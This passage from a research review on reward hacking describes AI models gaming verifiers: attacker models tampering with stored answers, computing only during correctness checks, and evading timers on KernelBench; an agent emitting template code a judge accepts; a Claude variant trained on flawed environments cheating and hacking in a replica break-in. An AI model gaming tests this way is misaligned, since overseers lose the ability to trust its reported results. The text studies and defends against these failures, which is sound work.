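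A KernelBench task from the later study fits the nearest-unblocked argument well. The attacker first tampered with the saved correct answers, then read them, and then altered the reference program. After repairs stopped all three attacks, it did the real work only during the correctness check and returned empty results during the speed test. The next repair checked the timed results as well, so the attacker computed a single correct answer and reused it. A fifth repair changed the input on every run. Three more attacks failed, and the system labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 later beat it by moving the work to hardware that the timer did not measure.

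As that case shows, three failed attacks are a weak reason to stop. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of finding a flaw, all three will miss it about 30 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues state that the label is not a security guarantee.

### Preparing for stronger models

Designers have to prepare a reward with the models they have, but a more capable system may later train on it. Zeng and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the weaker attacker, Luna, the verifier's code during the repairs. Opus 5, which also had the code, later succeeded in 63.1 percent of its attacks, compared with 91.2 percent when Luna had worked without the code.

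The repairs also made two other, stronger models less successful when they didn't have the code. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 43.5 to 7.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 23.2 to 8.2 percent. With the code, GPT-5.6-Sol still succeeded in 49.3 percent of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.2 percent.

Zhong and colleagues had reported a more complete repair of KernelBench. They used Gemini 3 Flash to make the repairs and shared useful ones between tasks, since all the tasks use the same grading software. This cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of successful exploits from 76 percent to zero and Claude Opus 4.7's from 61 percent to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, which have less software in common, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39 to 17 percent.

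The zero success rates apply to attackers that could not read the verifier's code. Zeng and colleagues later repaired 53 KernelBench tasks and also measured a zero success rate for Opus 5 without the code, but the model succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts when it could read the code. A designer who tested only without the code would have concluded that no flaws remained.

Results were weaker on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. Without the code, the success rate of Opus 5's attacks fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent. Honest success fell from 95.3 to 90.3 percent for Opus 5, and from 92.5 to 84.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The repairs cost about $1.65 per task, compared with the estimated $2,400 in computing that a laboratory spends on each task in training. Designers could therefore afford many more rounds, but they would need to keep checking that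 correct work still passes.

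## Whether a flaw found by search is learned in training

A designer who has repaired a reward, attacked it again and found nothing new would like to conclude that it is safe to train on. Some flaws almost certainly remain, because a reward misranks some pair of randomised policies unless it is constant or orders them all correctly. The reward can still be safe in practice if training never reaches those flaws or gains nothing from them. The designer's conclusion therefore depends on four premises:

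1. The search is at least as good at finding flaws as training will be.
2. The search covers the situations and actions that the policy will meet.
3. The evaluator that settled each case was right.
4. The flaws that remain are too hard to find, or pay too little, for training to teach them.

The last premise also matters for flaws that the search did find, because some of them may never affect training even if nobody fixes them.

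### Is the search as strong as training?

A language model told to cheat looks for flaws directly, and the strongest of these attackers can hack most of the terminal tasks they attempt. A model in training usually starts by trying to do the task, so it has to come across a flaw by accident. But it makes many more attempts than an attacker does, and each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely.

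In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw that was found only in training. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks on a simulated phone with apps for email, calendars and shopping. Its verifier compares every change the agent makes with a reference sequence, and a language model judges flexible details such as the wording of a message. When the researchers used an early version as a training reward, the agent learned to send the user messages full of nested template code. The judge accepted these messages even though they contained no useful information, and the code grew more complex as training continued.

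The exploit appeared on search questions, where the agent's answer to the user was the only action the verifier expected. The researchers added a check on the style of messages, and the exploit did not return in later experiments.

Froger and colleagues also ran metamorphic tests on the verifier, using altered reference solutions, but they acknowledge that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 trajectories, but the trajectories came from running existing models on the benchmark, so they are weak evidence of what a policy trained against the verifier would produce.

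Verifiers can also become less reliable as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. The review suggests that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how many exploitable errors a policy will find, although nobody has measured this directly during training. A designer can reduce the risk by repeating the search on the policy's outputs during training.

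### What the search environment leaves out

A reward that otherwise works well can fail because the search left out a single action. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for good rewards, not for flaws in a given one, so the result applies here by analogy. The tasks were small grid worlds in which an agent had to find keys and open doors. Each candidate reward added a bonus to the task's own reward for satisfying four "needs": seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. Metoyer used 1,560 training runs to choose how much each need was worth, how far each event reduced it and how quickly it grew back.

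Metoyer then retrained agents on a task from the search, using one of the winning rewards. In 20 of the 40 runs, the agents also had a free action that set all four needs to zero.

| | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that learned to solve the task | 20 | 4 |

Agents trained without any bonus averaged 0.286, so the bonus had become worse than none at all. (That comparison used different random seeds, and Metoyer had not planned a formal test of it.)

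The reward's formula shows what went wrong. At each step the bonus equals the fall in

> V = sum over the four needs of (weight × need²)

Each need starts at 0.5. The weights in this reward are all positive and add up to about 2.56, so V starts at 2.56 × 0.25 = 0.64, which is also the largest total bonus an agent can receive in an episode. An agent that presses reset on its first step gets all of it without touching a key or a door. Metoyer made this calculation before the experiment and predicted the collapse from it.

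Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 percent of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would. The reset probably did its damage by giving agents the bonus that had been guiding them toward keys and doors.

A designer who thought to include the reset action could have found the problem with the same arithmetic, or with a script that pressed reset once. Metoyer recommends adding every exploit the designer can anticipate to the environments used for selection. This helps only with known shortcuts, such as a reset button. Metoyer ran the reset test on only one task and one reward.

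### Is the evaluator right?

If the evaluator approves a bad output, the search treats a real flaw as a false alarm, and if the evaluator rejects a good output, the designer repairs something that was not broken. Rajan measures how much the evaluator matters, using data that developers had already used to train a model.

The data came from SWE-smith, a project that creates coding tasks by inserting bugs into existing software. Its developers fine-tuned a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 recorded attempts. They kept each attempt because its patch had passed the task's tests, so the tests served as a reward. Rajan extracted the patches from 3,973 attempts and set aside 280 that matched the reference solution. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task across 12 software projects, ran each alongside the reference solution, and got a clear result for 873.

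| Standard for counting a patch | Patches | Share of 873 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Either of two model reviewers then judges it wrong | 92 | 10.5% |
| The first reviewer judges it wrong | 60 | 6.9% |
| Both reviewers judge it wrong | 56 | 6.4% |

Some of the wrong patches were obvious cheats. One skipped the exact path the test checked, and another detected the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in its own table. But the first reviewer judged 91 of the 169 differences harmless, for instance because two programs listed the same items in a different order, and could not decide on another 18.

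In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. A designer who treated the reference as ground truth would have counted those as false accepts and perhaps written new tests to reject them. The reviewers could be wrong too, since they were all language models and no person labelled any of the cases.

Rajan found similar rates in the data used to train a second agent on R2E-Gym. Of 485 patches, 16.7 percent differed from the reference on a case in the issue, and the first reviewer judged 5.4 percent to be wrong. In a third collection, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review confirmed errors in 2.3 percent of 384 rewarded attempts. Wrong fixes do reach real training data, but Rajan did not train models with and without them, so these figures cannot show what the agents learned from them.

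### Does training profit from the flaws that remain?

A model learns to exploit a flaw during training only if its outputs can reach the flaw and exploiting it earns enough reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who planted false accepts in a checker for arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, the trained model answered 85.6 percent of problems correctly. When the word "python" triggered a false accept, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because using it did not earn enough reward.

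The loss of accuracy tracked the product of how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. A trigger that the model never produces therefore has no effect, however much reward it would bring. The outcome also depends on luck. In one case the review cites, a language-model judge could be fooled by empty answers, and five of ten otherwise identical training runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. One training run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

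The best test so far of naturally occurring flaws found almost no harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a small coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The reward came from the original tests in one condition, about three per task, and from about 105 automatically generated tests per task in the other. The conditions were otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps each. Both groups of models were scored with the generated tests on exercises they had not seen.

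The models trained on the stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained on the weak tests, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.75 points. Yet the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Results were similar for two other small models.

The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the model was already making. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected stayed flat in the main experiment and did not grow when training continued to twice as many steps. The researcher examined all 2,821 of these programs from the main experiment and found that only about 48 percent contained real bugs.

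The effect was probably small partly because each wrong program was specific to its task. The largest group of errors was 55 different programs, so a model rewarded for one of them learned nothing that would help it pass another task. By contrast, Gaia2's template code worked on many questions, as did the list of every number from 1 to 100 in the earlier arithmetic example. A designer with a limited budget should probably first repair the flaws that one behaviour can trigger across many tasks.

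The MBPP result may not hold for stronger models. The models tested had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A larger model working for hours in a real software project has more ways to discover a general trick.

The experiment also tested an audit that needed little compute. Before training, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward that wrong programs later earned on each task. The audit therefore predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs, although those rewards did little damage.

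### What leaderboards can add

Rajan looked for signs that finished models had benefited from such flaws. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty, mostly because the hackable tasks were easier to pass by any means. To see whether this explained the whole gap, Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets of tasks that Claude had passed, honestly or not.

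For the 28 tasks hacked in the first run, 9 percent of random sets had a gap at least as large, so the result could easily be chance. For the 29 tasks hacked in at least two of three runs, the gap was 30.9 points, and only 1.4 percent of random sets had one at least as large. Weak tests seem to raise scores somewhat more than the ease of the tasks explains. The comparison is delicate because 35 of the 39 passable tasks were hackable, which left only four to compare them with.

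Even a firm result would not show that the submitted models had learned to exploit tests. They may have passed with correct patches, or with wrong patches that were real attempts to solve the task. Rajan also looked at one agent trained by reinforcement learning on R2E-Gym. It solved 43 percent of the flagged tasks and 29 percent of the others, a difference that would often arise by chance in so small a sample. The flagged tasks in that comparison included the three that the original attacker had passed only with the official fix.

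### Predicting how training will fail

Designers would benefit from a way to predict, before a full training run, which flaws will matter. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could calculate the ground truth exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action, such as a tool-use request, based on ten features of the situation. A language model is asked to name the features that caused each decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, a program can work out which features caused the decision and score the explanation for naming exactly those.

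The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers and recorded the true score throughout. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

They audited the verifiers before training, without using a model. For 60 situations, they wrote explanations of known quality, some accurate, some padded with irrelevant features and some plainly wrong. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. They then used a short pilot run to measure how often every attempt in a group got the same reward, which leaves the training method nothing to compare.

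The true score was 0.73 at the start. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Pairs misranked in the audit | Final true score | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 | The model improved |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 | Little or no harm |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.82 | Little harm |
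| Rewards naming the causes, ignores extras | 13% | 0.69 | Padding |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 | Errors drowned out the signal |
| Asks only whether the named features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 | Padding |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 | No signal in 137 of 150 steps |

The two verifiers that led the model to pad its explanations are easy to exploit because naming more features can never lower the score. In one explanation from late in training, the model named eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first run with the verifier that misranked 21 percent of pairs, the reported score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

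The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest error rate in the audit, but it did less damage than the two that produced padding. Nearly every attempt already gave the right decision, so nearly every attempt earned full reward and training mostly stood still. That is why the designer needs the pilot as well as the audit. Arunkumar and colleagues combine the two in a formula:

> damage ≈ β · s · u

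Damage is how far the final true score falls below the score from training with the exact verifier. The share of misranked pairs is s, and the share of training steps with something to compare is u. In the first set of runs, β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. The same amount of misranking therefore did more than twice as much damage when the verifier overrated explanations, for the same reason that false accepts do more harm than false rejects.

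The size of a verifier's errors mattered much less than their effect on rankings. A verifier with one rule missing from its copy of the policy gave scores 0.3 to 0.4 below the true ones, but it ranked explanations almost correctly and did no measurable harm. A language-model judge gave scores well above the true ones at the start of training (0.88 against 0.73), so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. In the audit, the judge misranked 9 percent of pairs and slightly underrated explanations on average. After training with the judge, the true score was 0.87, about the same as with the exact verifier, though this was a single run.

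The formula predicts the type of failure better than its size. The researchers fitted it to the first set of runs after training had finished, so only the later runs test its predictions. In ten later runs with different models and software, the verifier that checks only whether the named features determine the decision did some damage every time, and in seven of them the damage was clearly larger than chance. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and five attempts to explain the difference failed.

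The damage also depended on the model's ability. One weak model lost only 0.017 to the padding flaw, but it lost 0.087 after more preliminary training had raised its starting score from 0.67 to 0.76. A better model may therefore gain from exploiting a flaw that does no harm in a pilot with a small one.

### What else a flawed reward can teach

A model that learns to exploit one reward may also behave badly elsewhere. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by training a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, which they nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on many graded tasks. It also hacked in a replica of the situation in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

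On tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

Earlier experiments found that bad behaviour spread more widely. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Rajan also cites work from the same year by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that cheating learned in real coding environments led to broader misbehaviour. Astral Codex Ten calls the newer result potentially great news, since the harm from training on flawed rewards may stay confined to graded tasks. That would be less comforting for coding agents, whose everyday work is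 full of tests that look like a grader. The newer experiment also used environments chosen for their flaws, so it does not show how many flawed tasks in a normal training mixture would produce this effect.

### Using the expensive evaluator during training

A designer can reserve part of the evaluation budget for checking outputs that the policy produces during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to do this when the evaluator can check only a fraction of those outputs. In one of their two environments, a model solves programming problems, and the ordinary verifier will run a test function that the model supplies, so the model can pass by writing a lenient test. A stronger verifier always runs the real tests. About a quarter of the model's attempts were already hacks when training began.

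Whether training discourages a hack depends on the reward the designer gives it once it is caught. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains four hacks, each with a reward of 3.5, and 12 failures, each with 0.5. The average is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it and training reinforces it. If the stronger verifier catches the four hacks and cuts their reward to 0.5, all 16 attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught hack to −2.5, which is as far below a failure's reward as 3.5 is above it. The average becomes −0.25 and each hack is 2.25 below it, so training discourages the hack as strongly as it would have reinforced it.

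They also checked groups with the fewest passing attempts first. The training method divides each attempt's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. If k of 16 attempts pass and the rest fail, the push toward each passing attempt is

> √(15(16 − k) / 16k)

This is 3.75 when one attempt passes and 0.56 when 12 do. An undetected hack therefore gains most when few other attempts in its group pass, so checking such groups prevents the most harm.

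The table shows the share of hacks in the last 10 of 40 training steps. In every row except the first, the evaluator checked about a third of passing attempts and each hack it caught received −2.5.

| What the evaluator checked | Attempts that were hacks |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 53% |
| Single attempts at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to 0% |

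Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as either random method, because fewer attempts passed once the hacks had disappeared. The heavier penalty was necessary. In another run that checked eight of these groups at each step, 46 percent of late attempts were hacks when a caught hack got the ordinary reward for failure, compared with 0.04 percent when it got −2.5.

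The second environment was a number puzzle that the model could cheat on by changing the target. Compared with checking every passing attempt, this method used 28 percent as many checks, and its accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points. Random checks with a statistical correction for the unchecked attempts also suppressed hacking there, but accuracy ended 6 to 12 points lower, apparently because the corrections made each update too noisy.

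A budget can also be too small. When the evaluator checked only a tenth of passing attempts on the programming problems, hacks made up 40 percent of late attempts in one run and 45 percent in another. Li and colleagues could often tell in advance whether a budget would suffice by calculating whether the total push toward hacks was positive or negative at the start of training. This correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had committed to a prediction beforehand.

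With checking during training, the designer no longer has to assume that an attacker is as good at finding flaws as the policy, or that the search covered the right situations, because the evaluator checks what the policy actually does. But the premise that the evaluator is right becomes more important, because training will push the policy toward anything the stronger verifier misses. Li and colleagues assumed that theirs missed nothing.

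The number of checks required also limits the approach. One run on the number puzzle, with a model of 3 billion parameters, used 1,498 checks in 40 steps. A test suite can easily handle that many, but laboratory assays and reviews by a software maintainer cannot. A search before training can need far fewer checks, as when the docking researchers tested 128 molecules. The experiments also started after hacking had become common and lasted only 40 steps, so they do not show whether the same checks would stop hacking from emerging or keep it away. Where enough checks are practical, it makes sense to search first, so that training does not begin with a flaw that any attacker could find, and then check a share of the outputs to catch what the search missed.

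In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, not as a complete statement of the goal. In the standard example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The reward doesn't cover lava, and it would have worked equally well on grass and dirt whether the designer considered lava harmless or disastrous. The robot therefore treats both as possible and goes around the lava. This could protect against flaws that no search has found, but only if the system can represent the feature that matters, which here means distinguishing lava from dirt.
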